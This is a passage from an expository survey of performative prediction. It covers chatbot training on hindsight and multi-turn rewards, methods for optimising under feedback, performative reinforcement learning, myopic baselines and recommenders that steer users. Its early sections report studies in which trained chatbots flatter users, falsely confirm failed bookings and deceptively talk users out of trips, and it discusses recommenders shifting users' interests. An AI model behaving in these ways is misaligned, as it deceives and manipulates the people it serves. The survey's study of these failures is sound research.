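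Hindsight training also made the chatbot more truthful on tests unrelated to shopping. Its average score on a set of tests for false claims was 0.50, compared with 0.44 for the original model and 0.43 after training on immediate ratings. The effect on sycophancy was smaller. The chatbot scored 0.667 after hindsight training, compared with 0.685 for the original model and 0.700 after training on immediate ratings, where lower is better. The difference between the two effects would make sense if hindsight mainly discourages claims that the outcome can prove false.

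### Rewards for the rest of the conversation

Some mistakes become apparent later in the same conversation. In an example from *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025), a user asks for a program that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies the program immediately but wrongly guesses that the user wants to remove punctuation and common words. Another first asks what the user needs. A language model that judged only immediate helpfulness preferred the first reply.

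Wu and colleagues instead reward a reply for the conversation that is likely to follow:

multi-turn reward = E[R(whole conversation)], with the remaining turns drawn from a simulation.

The reward R is the sum of a score for completing the task and a score for how well the chatbot interacts with the user, minus a penalty for length. A language model plays the user, who has a goal that the chatbot cannot see. To limit computation, the simulation covers only the next w turns, and w = 0 gives an immediate reward. In the example, the multi-turn reward was higher for the question.

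The researchers trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B in this way and compared it with the original model, both with and without an instruction to ask questions. Simulated users produced these results:

| | Original model | Instructed to ask questions | Trained on multi-turn reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of documents to the intended text (BLEU score) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs that passed their tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
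| Correct answers to maths problems | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

Wu and colleagues report that, among 201 people who wrote documents with a chatbot, multi-turn training raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time spent by 10.4% compared with the original model. The study does not isolate the benefit of looking ahead, because nobody used a version trained on immediate rewards. Wu and colleagues compared the two kinds of training with simulated users on the document task, where looking one to three turns ahead worked better than using only the immediate reward.

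On a separate test, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model. But it answered only 72% of the clear questions directly, down from 90%.

### Matching the remedy to the fault

The multi-turn reward covers only what happens before the conversation ends, so a false booking confirmation would keep its high score unless the simulated user discovered the error by then. Hindsight ratings can include later events, but they still depend on the user's approval.

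| Mistake | When the user is likely to notice | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot guesses what the user wants | Later in the conversation | Multi-turn reward |
| It confirms a booking that failed | After the conversation | Hindsight rating |
| It tells a user who was at fault that he was right | Perhaps never | A standard other than the user's approval |

Measuring whether users return would not correct misplaced approval, because people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more willing to return to the flattering chatbot. A longer horizon can also encourage manipulation, as a later section discusses.

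A developer can instead have someone other than the user judge the replies, but that judge may also make mistakes. Sharma and colleagues found that a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes gave higher scores to replies with more potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies of this kind. They first mixed standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, although they improved the model's scores on safety tests. The researchers then had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot switched from falsely confirming bookings to deceptively talking users out of their trips, which the judge was less likely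 to flag as harmful.

Cheng and colleagues also suggest warning users when a chatbot may be flattering them, since people may value praise less once they know it is insincere. They did not test whether such a warning would change the ratings.

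## How to optimise with the response in view

To choose a model by its performative risk, a company has to estimate how the data would change if it deployed a different model. It can assume what form the response takes and estimate the details, try many models while assuming very little, or look for signs of the response in old records. With stronger assumptions, the company needs fewer trials on real people, but a wrong assumption can leave it with a worse model than ordinary retraining would have found.

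### Following the full gradient

*Performative gradient descent*, which Izzo and colleagues introduced in 2021, estimates both terms of the performative gradient. The company must know what type of distribution the data follow, such as a normal distribution, but not how that distribution depends on the model. Let f(θ) stand for the part that depends on it, for example average demand at price θ. In each round, the company

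1. deploys the current model and estimates f(θ) from the new data,
2. averages ∇ℓ over the same data to get the ordinary term,
3. compares f(θ) with the estimates from earlier models to find how fast f changes with θ,
4. uses this rate to calculate the missing term, and
5. takes a gradient step with the sum of the two terms.

The first few steps use only the ordinary term, because there are no earlier models to compare.

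In the pricing example, average demand is 100 − θ and the best price is 50, but the shop does not know this. Suppose it charges 60 and gets 40 customers. The ordinary term is −40, so with a step size of 0.1 the shop raises its price to 64, and 36 customers come. It can now estimate the slope of demand as

(36 − 40) / (64 − 60) = −1.

The loss is the price times demand with the sign reversed, so the missing term is −64 × (−1) = +64.

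| | Without the response term | With the response term |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at a price of 64 | −36 | −36 + 64 = +28 |
| Next price | 67.6 | 61.2 |
| Revenue, compared with 2,304 at a price of 64 | 2,190 | 2,375 |
| Price after many steps | 100 | 50 |

The slope estimate is sensitive to noise. If each demand figure could be off by one customer, the estimated slope could be anywhere between −1.5 and −0.5, and the missing term anywhere between 32 and 96. If the missing term came out at 32, the shop would raise its price again. Larger price changes would reduce the effect of noise, but if demand followed a curve, a slope measured between two distant prices would be inaccurate. Izzo and colleagues prove that, with a suitable step size, the method reaches a point where the gradient is nearly zero. How close to zero depends on how accurately the company can measure f. Their proof covers a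 model with one parameter and normally distributed data, and assumes that the performative risk is convex.

Step 3 requires at least d earlier deployments for a model with d parameters, so the method suits small models. Izzo and colleagues tested it on simulated data that fit its assumptions. The method found better prices for five goods than ordinary gradient steps did, and it reduced the performative risk of a spam filter by about 9%. In a regression where the stable model was far from optimal, it reduced the risk more than tenfold.

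Even an exact gradient can lead to a poor model if the performative risk has several local minima. Miller and colleagues prove that the risk is convex, and so has only one, under two conditions. The sensitivity ε must be at most m/(2L), which is half the threshold for retraining to converge. Also, the data from any weighted average of two models must not produce a higher average loss than a mixture, with the same weights, of the data from those two models.

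When the response shifts the data in proportion to θ, the performative risk can be convex no matter how strong the response is. Suppose the average outcome is εθ and the loss is the squared error. Retraining multiplies θ by ε each round, so θ diverges if ε is above 1. But the performative risk is (1 − ε)²θ² plus a constant, so gradient descent on it leads to θ = 0 for any ε except 1, where every θ has the same risk.

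### Fitting a model of the response

Instead of estimating the response at every step, a company can estimate it once and do the rest on a computer. Miller and colleagues develop this *two-stage* method for responses of the form

z = z₀ + Aθ,

where z₀ is what the data would be at θ = 0 and the matrix A describes the response. In the first stage, the company deploys models with randomly chosen parameters and estimates A by linear regression. It also deploys θ = 0 repeatedly to collect examples of z₀. In the second stage, it can simulate the data for any candidate model by adding Aθ to these examples, and it picks the model with the lowest average loss. A shop would try several prices, draw a straight line through the demand figures and calculate the best price from the line.

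If the loss is well behaved, the number of samples the two-stage method needs to come within Δ of the lowest risk grows as d/Δ, where d is the number of parameters. *Derivative-free* methods, which only compare the scores of slightly different models, need about d²/Δ². Ignoring constants, that is 1,000 samples versus a million for ten parameters and Δ = 0.01. In a simulation of loan applicants who adjust their records to suit a bank's model, the two-stage method needed a few thousand samples, while a derivative-free method had not fully converged after a million. The simulated applicants responded exactly as the two-stage method assumes.

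Real people will not respond exactly as a model assumes. In *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, Lin and Zrnic (2023) ask whether a response model can be useful even if it is wrong. One of their examples is a coin that comes up heads with probability ½ + μθ + ηθ², where θ is the predicted probability of heads. The company assumes ½ + βθ, which omits the quadratic term. It deploys predictions spread evenly between 0 and 1, fits β, and calculates the best θ as if its assumption were true. The table shows the results for μ = 0.1 and η = 0.3 with unlimited data.

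| | θ | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining until stable | 0.74 | 0.194 |
| Wrong response model, fitted on predictions from 0 to 1 | 0.96 | 0.117 |
| Wrong response model, fitted on predictions from 0 to ½ | 0.68 | 0.207 |
| Optimal | 1 | 0.100 |

The wrong model achieves most of the possible improvement over retraining when the company tries the full range of predictions. If the company cautiously tries only predictions up to ½, it underestimates the response at higher values and does worse than it would by retraining.

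Lin and Zrnic prove that the extra risk compared with the optimal model is at most

2 × (misspecification error + statistical error).

The misspecification error is the largest gap, over all models, between a model's true risk and the risk implied by the fitted response model, and more data will not reduce it. The statistical error comes from fitting β to a limited sample, and for many problems it shrinks as one over the square root of the sample size. In the second row of the table, the misspecification error is 0.075, so the guarantee is 0.15. The actual extra risk is only 0.017, compared with 0.094 for retraining. Because the guarantee is higher than retraining's extra risk, the company could not have used it alone to tell which method was better.

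*Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) also bounds how far the chosen model can be from the optimal one if either the true risk or the modelled risk is strongly convex. It recommends assuming that the modelled risk is strongly convex, because the company usually does not know the true risk.

### Searching without a response model

A company that doesn't know what form the response takes can treat each model as an action in a bandit problem and look for the one with the lowest performative risk. *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) uses the data that result from deploying a model as well as the model's score. Because the company knows its own loss function, it can calculate how any other model would have scored on those data.

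Suppose the company has deployed θ and wants to know about θ′. It can estimate Risk(θ′, D(θ)) from its records. The only unknown is how much the data would change if it deployed θ′ instead. If ε is again the sensitivity of the data and K limits how fast the loss changes with the case, then

PR(θ′) is within Kε × |θ′ − θ| of Risk(θ′, D(θ)).

If the company had only a score, it would also have to account for the change in the loss from predicting with θ′ instead of θ, which is often much larger.

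In the earlier coin example with two values of x, θ lies between 0 and ½, K is 1 and ε is 0.3. Suppose the company deploys θ = 0 and θ = 0.25, with performative risks of 0.25 and 0.225, and has enough data to ignore sampling errors. On the data from the second model, θ = 0.5 would have a risk of 0.325. The response could reduce this by at most 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075, to 0.25, which is still above 0.225, so θ = 0.5 cannot be optimal. The same reasoning rules out every θ above 0.40 or below 0.056. If the company had only the two performative risks, it would have to assume that the risk could change by up to 2.3 per unit of θ, and could rule out only values below 0.011.

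Jagadeesan and colleagues' algorithm works in phases. In each phase, it spreads a grid over the remaining models and deploys the grid points in random order. After each deployment, it discards every model whose lowest possible risk is above another model's highest possible risk. It also skips grid points with no remaining models near them. The next phase uses a finer grid and more data per model. If people do not respond to the deployed model, data from one deployment are enough to compare all the models, apart from sampling error.

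The models the algorithm deploys approach the optimum even if the performative risk is not convex. But the company has to supply K and ε, and if it sets ε too low, it may discard the best model. In the worst case, the number of deployments also grows exponentially with the number of parameters. When the company knows that the data shift in proportion to θ, as in the two-stage method, it can avoid this exponential growth by using another algorithm from Jagadeesan and colleagues.

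### Learning the response from past predictions

A company may be able to estimate the response without new experiments if it has kept a record of its predictions. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, consider predictions that affect only the outcome of the person they concern, not that person's features x. They train a second model to predict the outcome y from x and the earlier prediction ŷ. If this model captures the causal effect of ŷ, the company can use it to estimate the consequences of a new predictive model by replacing the old predictions with the new model's.

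The effect of ŷ is hard to separate from that of x because ŷ is usually calculated from x, so the two vary together. Suppose the average outcome is x + 0.5ŷ and the old model always predicted 2x. The average outcome in the records is then 2x. It would also be 2x if predictions had no effect and the outcome were always 2x, or if the outcome always matched the prediction. For a new model that predicts 3x, these two explanations imply outcomes of 2x and 3x, while the true average is 2.5x. More records from the old model would not rule out either explanation, because its prediction would still always be 2x.

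Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three conditions under which the effect can be separated:

| Condition | Why it helps | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| The predictions contain some randomness | People with the same features received different predictions | The records cover only predictions that people could actually have received |
| The prediction rule is more complex than the direct effect of the features | Some patterns in the outcomes can come only from the predictions | The company must know that the direct effect is simpler |
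| The predictions fall into separate classes | Outcomes jump at the cutoff between classes | Away from the cutoff, the company must assume that the effects of features and predictions add up |

Randomising predictions requires the fewest assumptions, and some systems already add noise to their predictions to protect privacy. But a lender using this approach would have to set interest rates partly at random, which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues say regulation prevents.

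To see how complexity helps, suppose the old model had predicted 2x + x², so that the average outcome was 2x + 0.5x². If the company knows that the direct effect of x is a straight line, the x² term can come only from the prediction, and its coefficient gives the prediction's correct effect, 0.5. If the direct effect also contained 0.2x², the coefficient would be 0.7, and the company would mistake that for the prediction's effect.

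The third condition works like comparing applicants just above and just below a bank's cutoff. The two groups are nearly identical but receive different predictions, so a sudden difference in their outcomes must come from the predictions.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested the method on census records with simulated responses. Including ŷ as an input produced a model that remained accurate under a new prediction rule when any of the three conditions held, but gave worse results than leaving it out when none did. They recommend using the method for small changes to an existing model, because larger changes depend more on the assumptions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe identifying the causal effect as an important practical obstacle, and a company cannot attempt it without having saved its predictions.

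### When the rules depend on the policy

Most of these methods assume that the data depend only on the current model. When the effects of past actions persist, a company can use reinforcement learning, as in the fairness experiments by Yin and colleagues, or a simpler look-ahead rule like the one Kiyohara and colleagues propose for platforms. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the rewards R(s, a) and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) stay the same whatever policy the system follows. But these may change with the policy, for example when pedestrians learn how self-driving cars behave and start to cross the road differently. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) drops the assumption that they are fixed.

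Let V(π, π′) be the total discounted reward of policy π when people respond to policy π′. A performatively optimal policy maximises V(π, π), where both arguments change together. Standard planning fixes π′ at the current policy and maximises over π alone. It is therefore myopic about how people would respond to a change of policy, even if it plans many steps ahead.

Mandal and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions. Suppose a radio station plays a new song with probability θ and a hit otherwise. A new song brings a reward of ½ − εθ and a hit brings ½ + εθ, perhaps because listeners enjoy hits more when they hear them less often. With ε = 0.2, a station that plays new songs a quarter of the time gets 0.45 for each of them and 0.55 for each hit, an average of 0.525. Under standard planning, the station would switch to playing only hits and expect 0.55. But listeners would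 tire of the hits, and the station would get only 0.5. New songs would then also bring 0.5, so the policy is stable. A higher discount factor would not help, because it scales all totals equally (with γ = 0.99, each is 100 times the reward per step).

Mandal and colleagues prove that repeated planning converges to a stable policy if the objective includes a strong enough penalty on the squared time spent in each state-action pair. The required penalty grows as 1/(1 − γ)⁴, so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes it 10,000 times as large. Even with ten states, γ = 0.9, and reward and transition sensitivities of 0.001, the theorem requires a penalty weight of about 197,000. If each reward is at most 1, the total reward cannot exceed 10, so the penalty would almost entirely determine the policy. Retraining may well converge with a much smaller penalty, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

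Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, aim for the optimal policy instead. Their algorithm makes a small random change u to the action probabilities and tests two policies, π + δu and π − δu, each in the environment that it creates. The difference

V(π + δu, π + δu) − V(π − δu, π − δu)

shows whether moving in the direction of u increases the reward once people have responded. If the radio station plays 20% new songs, for instance, it could try 25% and 15%. It would get 0.525 and 0.521, so it should play more new songs, whereas standard planning would tell it to play none.

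The algorithm estimates the gradient by averaging the results of many random changes. In each state, it then shifts the policy part of the way towards the action with the most favourable gradient, while keeping every action's probability above a minimum. This is a version of the *Frank–Wolfe* method, which keeps the probabilities valid.

Chen and Huang prove that the algorithm gets as close as desired to the optimal policy. They also have to change the objective, by adding a reward for randomness large enough to outweigh the environment's response. The result is optimal for this new objective, which may not be what the company wants. Their experiments used a weight of 0.5 on the added reward. With that weight, the radio station would play about 43% new songs and get 0.512 per step, achieving only half the possible gain over playing hits alone. In a simulated environment, their algorithm achieved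 higher total rewards than repeated retraining, with or without the added reward.

### The cost of finding out

Every method here learns from the effects of policies on people, and some of those policies will be bad. The first stage of the two-stage method chooses models at random, regardless of their effects on people. Jagadeesan and colleagues' algorithm stops using a model once it can rule that model out, and Chen and Huang's method tests only small changes to the current policy. Small changes do less harm, but their effects are harder to distinguish from noise.

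The number of trials can also be a problem. The table shows how many times more trials the theoretical guarantees require for a tenfold reduction in extra risk (or, for Chen and Huang, in lost reward).

| Method | Increase in trials |
|---|---|
| Two-stage method with the correct form of response | 10 times |
| Derivative-free search, if the performative risk is convex | 100 times |
| Fitted response model that may be wrong | 100 times for the statistical error, with no effect on misspecification |
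| Chen and Huang's algorithm | About 10,000 times |
| Jagadeesan and colleagues' general algorithm with ten parameters, in the worst case | A trillion times |

These are upper limits, and a method may do much better in practice. A platform that releases only a few dozen models a year could also test several at once in separate regions, as long as people in one region did not react to what happened in another.

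If people respond slowly, each trial also takes longer. Suppose only a tenth of the change in demand is visible when the shop next sets its price. After the increase from 60 to 64, it sees 39.6 customers instead of 36 and estimates a slope of −0.1 instead of −1. The response term is then only 6.4, and the shop raises its price to 67.3 when it should lower it. In a second paper, Izzo and colleagues extend performative gradient descent to populations that adapt gradually. They prove that the new version converges under certain conditions, and in their experiments it substantially outperformed earlier methods.

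Planning with an estimated response model avoids some of these trials, but the model's errors accumulate over time. Suppose the model has up to a 1% chance at each step of sending the environment to the wrong state. The chance that a simulated future has gone wrong could then reach 10% after ten steps and 63% after 100. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the error in the total discounted reward can reach about 1% of the maximum at γ = 0.5, 8% at γ = 0.9 and 50% at γ = 0.99. The error is smaller if the environment recovers from disturbances, as the audience's trust eventually does in the earlier example. If viewers who leave never return, one wrong prediction about who leaves affects every later step.

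## When a myopic policy is enough, and what beating one shows

Methods that take the response to a policy into account require trials and data, and they sometimes harm the people involved. A company considering one should first ask how much its myopic policy loses by ignoring that response.

### A test for harmless myopia

Let a be the action with the highest immediate reward in state s, and let b be any other action. Choosing a costs nothing if, for every b,

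R(s, a) − R(s, b) ≥ γ × (E[V(s′) | s, b] − E[V(s′) | s, a]),

where V is the value of continuing with the best policy. The left side is what a gains now, and the right side is what b gains later. If the inequality holds in every state, the myopic policy is optimal.

The company usually doesn't know V, but it can use the value of its own myopic policy instead. If the inequality holds in every state with those values, the myopic policy is optimal. If it fails in some state, switching to b there would improve the policy. In the trust example at γ = 0.9, High is worth 12.5 more than Low under the myopic policy. A sensational item gains 2 now but loses 0.9 × 0.5 × 12.5, or about 5.6, later. The platform could discover its mistake without knowing the best policy, as long as it knew how content affects trust.

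A rougher check needs even less information. If the highest and lowest rewards differ by r, the values of two states cannot differ by more than r/(1 − γ). If the choice of action shifts at most a share δ of the probability from some next states to others, myopia is harmless whenever the immediate advantage is at least

γδr/(1 − γ).

In High, the immediate advantage is 2, δ is 0.5 and r is 8, so sensational content is certainly the right choice for any γ up to 1/3. The exact limit is 5/12, but to find it the platform must also know how quickly trust recovers.

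Researchers have derived similar limits for particular problems. *Sufficient Conditions on the Optimality of Myopic Sensing in Opportunistic Channel Access* (2013) considers which communication channels a device should check and finds that, in one special case, the myopic choice is optimal if γ is at most ½.

### Cases that pass the test

The argument in four premises implies that the right side of the inequality is zero if actions have no effect on the next state, or all have the same effect. *Percentile Policies for Tracking of Markovian Random Processes with Asymmetric Cost* (2017) considers a system that tracks a random quantity, and lists independent draws of that quantity from a fixed distribution as one of the cases where the myopic policy is optimal.

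If every ad that a website could show annoys visitors equally, the site can pick the one that pays most. But if it can also leave the space empty, it has to weigh the annoyance against the revenue.

Sometimes the best action now is also the best in the long run. In the crossover example from the section on platforms, supplier group B becomes the better immediate choice once it has enough suppliers, and recommending it then attracts more suppliers to the group.

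Operations research, the study of decisions such as how much stock to hold, offers more general conditions. Sobel (1981), in *Myopic Solutions of Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, calls a solution myopic if one can deduce it from a problem with a single period. His main conditions are:

- The reward is the sum of a term for the state and a term for the action, L(s) + K(a).
- The next state depends on the action but not on the current state.
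- The decision-maker can repeat the solution of the single-period problem for ever.

Today's action then affects today's reward through K(a) and tomorrow's through L(s′). It has no effect after that, because tomorrow's action alone determines the state that follows. The best action is therefore the one that maximises

K(a) + γE[L(s′) | a].

This includes part of tomorrow's reward, so a solution that is myopic in Sobel's sense can differ from the γ = 0 policy. Suppose High trust is worth 6 more than Low, sensational content earns 2 more than sober content in either state, and the next level of trust depends only on the latest item. Trust will be High with probability ½ after a sensational item and probability 1 after a sober one. Sensational content then scores 2 + 3γ and sober content 6γ, so the platform needs to look only one step ahead to find that sober content is better if γ is above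 2/3.

A later correction, *A Note on "Myopic Solutions of Markovian Decision Processes and Stochastic Games"*, shows by example that somewhat stronger assumptions are necessary. Kantawala (2025), in *Epsilon-Optimal Policies for Average-Cost Separable MDPs with Perturbations*, studies the case where similar conditions hold only approximately. If they hold exactly, the same action is best in every state for the long-run average reward. If rewards and transition probabilities depart from these conditions by a small amount proportional to ε, always taking that action loses at most Cε per step. The proof does not give a value for C, so a company could not use it to decide whether its own departure from the conditions was small enough.

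### How much stock to order

This reasoning applies to an example in the course notes *Inventory management*. A shop pays 1 for each unit it orders, 2 for each unit left over at the end of the period and 5 for each unit of demand it cannot meet. Customers wait if the shop runs out. Demand has a binomial distribution with 50 trials and a 40% chance of success, with a mean of 20 units, and γ is 0.9.

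Let F be the probability that demand is no higher than the stock. One more unit costs 1 now and reduces the expected costs at the end of the period by 5(1 − F) − 2F. If the shop counts only this period's costs, it should add units until

0.9 × (5 − 7F) = 1,

which gives F = 0.556 and a target of 20 units. But a unit that the shop buys now is one that it need not buy next period, which saves 0.9. The extra unit therefore really costs only 0.1. Replacing the 1 in the equation with 0.1 gives F = 0.698 and a target of 22.

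| | Target of 20 | Target of 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Average stock left over | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Average unmet demand | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Average cost of leftovers and shortages per period | 9.6 | 8.2 |

The shop buys 20 units per period on average with either target, so the higher target cuts the other costs by about 14%. Looking further ahead would not change the target. Demand is never negative, so the shop never has more than 22 units left and can always order back up to 22.

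This can fail if the demand forecast changes. *Sequential Stochastic Optimization in Separable Learning Environments* (2021) considers a shop that updates its forecast as new data arrive, and proves that the single-period target is optimal if leftover stock never exceeds the next target. Suppose a shop stocks 22 umbrellas and sells 10, and a lower forecast then reduces the target to 8. The shop has 12 umbrellas left, four too many, and might have done better to order fewer.

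### Reasons to stay myopic anyway

Even if the test fails, a company may have good reasons to keep a myopic policy. It can fit one to the records it already has, whereas estimating how people respond usually takes several deployments. A myopic policy is also simpler to calculate, which is why *Myopic Solutions of Homogeneous Sequential Decision Processes* looks for more classes of problems with myopic solutions, including some in revenue management and investment.

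Immediate rewards are also less noisy than long-run totals. If each step adds independent noise of the same size, the variance of the discounted total is 1/(1 − γ²) times that of a single reward, or about 5.3 times at γ = 0.9 and 50 times at γ = 0.99. If an action affects only the immediate reward, a company that judges it by the total needs that many times as many observations to detect the effect. The extra noise may be worth accepting if the later effects are large, as in the trust example.

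A myopic policy also needs no model of the response, so errors in such a model cannot affect it. Suppose the platform does not know whether sensational content damages trust, and must choose one policy permanently. At γ = 0.9, starting from High, sober content is worth 80. Sensational content is worth 100 if it does no damage and 43.75 if it does the damage assumed earlier. The platform should choose sensational content unless it thinks the chance of damage is above 36%. Running an experiment first, if possible, may be better than either choice.

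### A long horizon without far-sighted behaviour

A company that does choose a long-horizon objective may still end up with a short-sighted policy. In *Completion vs Optimality*, Maass and Janzen (2026) simulated a bricklayer's career from age 16 to 65. Each year, a learning agent divides its time among seven activities and chooses how much effort to put into each. Laying blocks brings the highest reward but damages the knees most. The career ends early if the agent spends less than 15% of its time laying blocks over five years.

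The researchers used proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to maximise the undiscounted total reward over a career. In 20 runs, the average career ended at age 27.8, and every test career ended because the agent had laid too few blocks. An agent that maximised each year's reward would have spent all its time laying blocks, so simply favouring immediate reward does not explain this result. Maass and Janzen point out that the agent could not see how it had divided its time in earlier years, although the rule depended on it.

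They then let the agent practise on complete careers by replacing the early ending with a penalty. When they tested it under the original rule, its careers ended even earlier, at 24.7 on average. Every run reached 65 only when they fixed the division of time at its optimal values and let the agent choose just its effort. This agent also planned with an exact copy of the simulator. Even with this help, it started at maximum effort in eight runs out of ten and reduced its effort over the years. It adopted the high starting effort within the first 1% of training, and training on 13 years instead of 49 led to the same schedule.

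One likely reason is that the agent initially judges each action by the total reward that would follow if it kept behaving as it does now. In a simplified version with two levels of effort, Maass and Janzen prove that the first training update favours high effort, on average, if the immediate gain is larger than an upper bound on the later loss. This condition resembles the test for harmless myopia with γ = 1, except that V is now the value of an untrained policy. Under that policy, healthy knees may add little future reward because the agent will soon ruin them. The proof supports this explanation but doesn't confirm it, because it covers horizons of only up to about 10 years, shorter than any in the experiment.

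It is less clear how much reward the eight runs lost. They ended with a knee condition of 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.79 for a reference policy that the researchers calculated backwards from age 65. But healthier knees do not always mean a higher reward. One of the other two runs ended at 0.825, above the reference, after its reward had collapsed during training. In a second simulation, of a basketball career, only four of ten runs settled on the pattern of high early effort. This simulation used the same underlying code as the first, so it is not an independent check.

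### What to ask about a myopic baseline

Researchers often argue for a dynamics-aware method by showing that it beats a myopic baseline. How much this proves depends on several questions.

1. *Did the researchers retrain and tune the baseline?* A model that nobody updates may lose because it is out of date. Uneven tuning can also mislead. If five versions of a method are equally good, random errors will make the best result look about 1.16 standard deviations too good on average.
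2. *Did the baseline include a long-term proxy, such as retention?* Even a crude one can be enough. In the trust example, a sensational item gains 2 and has a 50% chance of losing the audience's trust. A platform that subtracts any amount above 4 for each loss of trust will choose sober content. The true later cost is about 28.
3. *Who chose the simulator's dynamics?* Researchers can always construct a world where looking ahead pays. This proves that such a world is possible, but not that a bank or a platform operates in one.
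4. *Did the rival method know those dynamics?* If it did, the result shows the value of perfect knowledge, which a real company would not have.
5. *Did the comparison include a random policy and a fixed one?* A random policy can reveal that the baseline is unusually bad, and a fixed rule can reveal that the gain does not require learning. In the lending simulator by Palit and colleagues, a fixed myopic rule with full information earned the most.
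6. *At what horizon does the ranking reverse?* A study that reports only the final result hides how long the rival was behind, as the Rawlsian policy was at first in the aid example.
7. *Did the researchers count the rival's learning costs?* People have to live with the bad decisions that an algorithm makes while it learns.

Yin and colleagues do well on the first and fourth questions, since they updated their baselines at every step and their own algorithms had to learn the dynamics. But they chose those dynamics themselves, and their main comparison includes no random or fixed policy. A fixed cutoff might have been a strong baseline, since it did well in the worked example, which is based on the same kind of model. The reported losses also leave out R-TD3's long training.

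Kiyohara and colleagues included a random policy, but they chose how viewers and suppliers join and leave, and their look-ahead policy was given the equations in one of the two experiments. They got the best KuaiRec result by trying several weights on the look-ahead policy, while the myopic policy had no similar setting to adjust. They also describe earlier methods that keep suppliers on a platform by giving them enough exposure, but they did not compare their policy with these methods.

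To support a claim about a deployed system, researchers have to measure how people respond instead of assuming it. A platform could randomly assign whole regions to the new policy or the current one, and keep retraining the current one as usual with the best long-term proxy available. It would have to choose largely self-contained regions, give people time to respond, and count any losses from exploration. Viewers in the same region share suppliers, so precision would depend mainly on the number of regions, and even a million viewers in two regions would provide only one comparison.

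Spotify's test of podcast rankings meets part of this standard, because it measured the response of real users, though not of podcasters.

When a field trial is too risky, researchers can fit a simulator to several past deployments and check whether it predicts the effects of one they left out. They can then vary the assumed response to the policy, including versions in which the myopic policy should win, and report where the ranking of the policies changes. A lender could compare that point with its own estimate of how borrowers respond.

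## Long-horizon optimisation that steers people

A policy that takes people's responses into account can lower its later losses by serving people better or by changing them. Krueger and colleagues describe a recommender that a company scores on how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its score by learning more about its users, but also by shifting their interests or driving away those whose clicks are hard to predict. A myopic objective does not reward changing users, because the benefit comes later. An objective with a longer horizon takes into account the harm to a platform from losing its audience's trust, but also the benefit of an audience with simpler tastes.

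### Making an outcome more certain

Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, work out what happens to a yes-or-no outcome when a company minimises performative risk. Let the true probability of a positive outcome be ½ + p and the predicted probability ½ + θ. The expected squared error is then

(θ − p)² + (¼ − p²).

As in the coin example, the first term is the model's error and the second is the variance of the outcome, which a company can reduce by pushing the probability towards 0% or 100%.

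Tsoy and colleagues assume a linear response,

p = αθ + (1 − |α|)s,

where ½ + s is the probability without any influence from the model and α, between −1 and 1, is the strength of the feedback. A positive α means that predictions tend to fulfil themselves, as when patients do better on a drug because they expect it to work. A negative α means that they tend to defeat themselves, as when drivers fill a road that an app has called clear. If people respond before the company measures its loss, the best prediction is

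θ = (1 − |α|)s / (1 − 2α),

or the nearest possible value if this is outside the range from −½ to ½. When α is ½ or more, the best prediction is always 0% or 100%.

Suppose a drug cures 60% of patients when predictions don't affect the outcome. A model trained in the ordinary way predicts 60%, because that is the cure rate in the old records.

| Feedback α | Ordinary training: predicted and actual | Minimising performative risk: predicted and actual |
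|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 60% and 60% | 67.5% and 62.3% |
| 0.5 | 60% and 60% | 100% and 80% |
| −0.3 | 60% and 54% | 54.4% and 55.7% |

At α = 0.5, the company claims that the drug always works, and the cure rate rises to 80%. If the cure rate had started at 40%, the company would predict that the drug never works, and the rate would fall to 20%. The loss is the same in both cases. Minimising squared error favours a predictable outcome, and whether that outcome is recovery or illness depends on which was slightly more common at the start.

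Tsoy and colleagues point out that even in the favourable case, where more patients recover, exaggerated predictions make it harder to find out which drug on the market is best.

The last row shows that taking the response into account can reduce steering. When predictions are self-defeating, ordinary training moves the outcome further from 60% than minimising performative risk does. This also holds in the long run, unless the feedback is so strong that the best predictions are extreme.

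In the table, the company needs no long horizon to benefit from steering, because people respond before it measures the loss. If it updates its model faster than people can respond, the benefit arrives only in later rounds. With γ = 0, it would then predict exactly 60%. With α = 0.3, one later round to consider and γ = 0.9, it would predict 62.9%, accepting an error now to raise the next round's cure rate to 60.9% (assuming the cure rate has no inertia of its own). When predictions are strongly self-defeating, a company with an unlimited horizon may alternate between extreme predictions. In Tsoy and colleagues' traffic example, drivers would then keep moving from one road to the other.

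These results apply to a single average outcome with a linear response. They show that an ordinary accuracy objective can lead to steering, but they don't establish how large α is for any real drug or road.

### Choosing a loss that includes the outcome

The harm in the drug example arises partly because squared error does not reward recovery. Kim and Perdomo (2023), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, point out that a loss can also express which outcomes people want. They distinguish *forecasting* an outcome from *steering* towards a good one, so they use "steering" for something desirable. If y is 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one, and ŷ is the prediction, squared error (ŷ − y)² is low when the forecast is accurate, while the loss 1 − y is low when the outcome is good, whatever the prediction.

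One of their examples is a school that uses predictions to decide which pupils need help. Suppose the school tutors a pupil if the system predicts she will drop out, and that tutoring raises her chance of graduating from 70% to 85% (these numbers are made up).

| Prediction | Chance of graduating | Expected squared error | Expected value of 1 − y |
|---|---|---|---|
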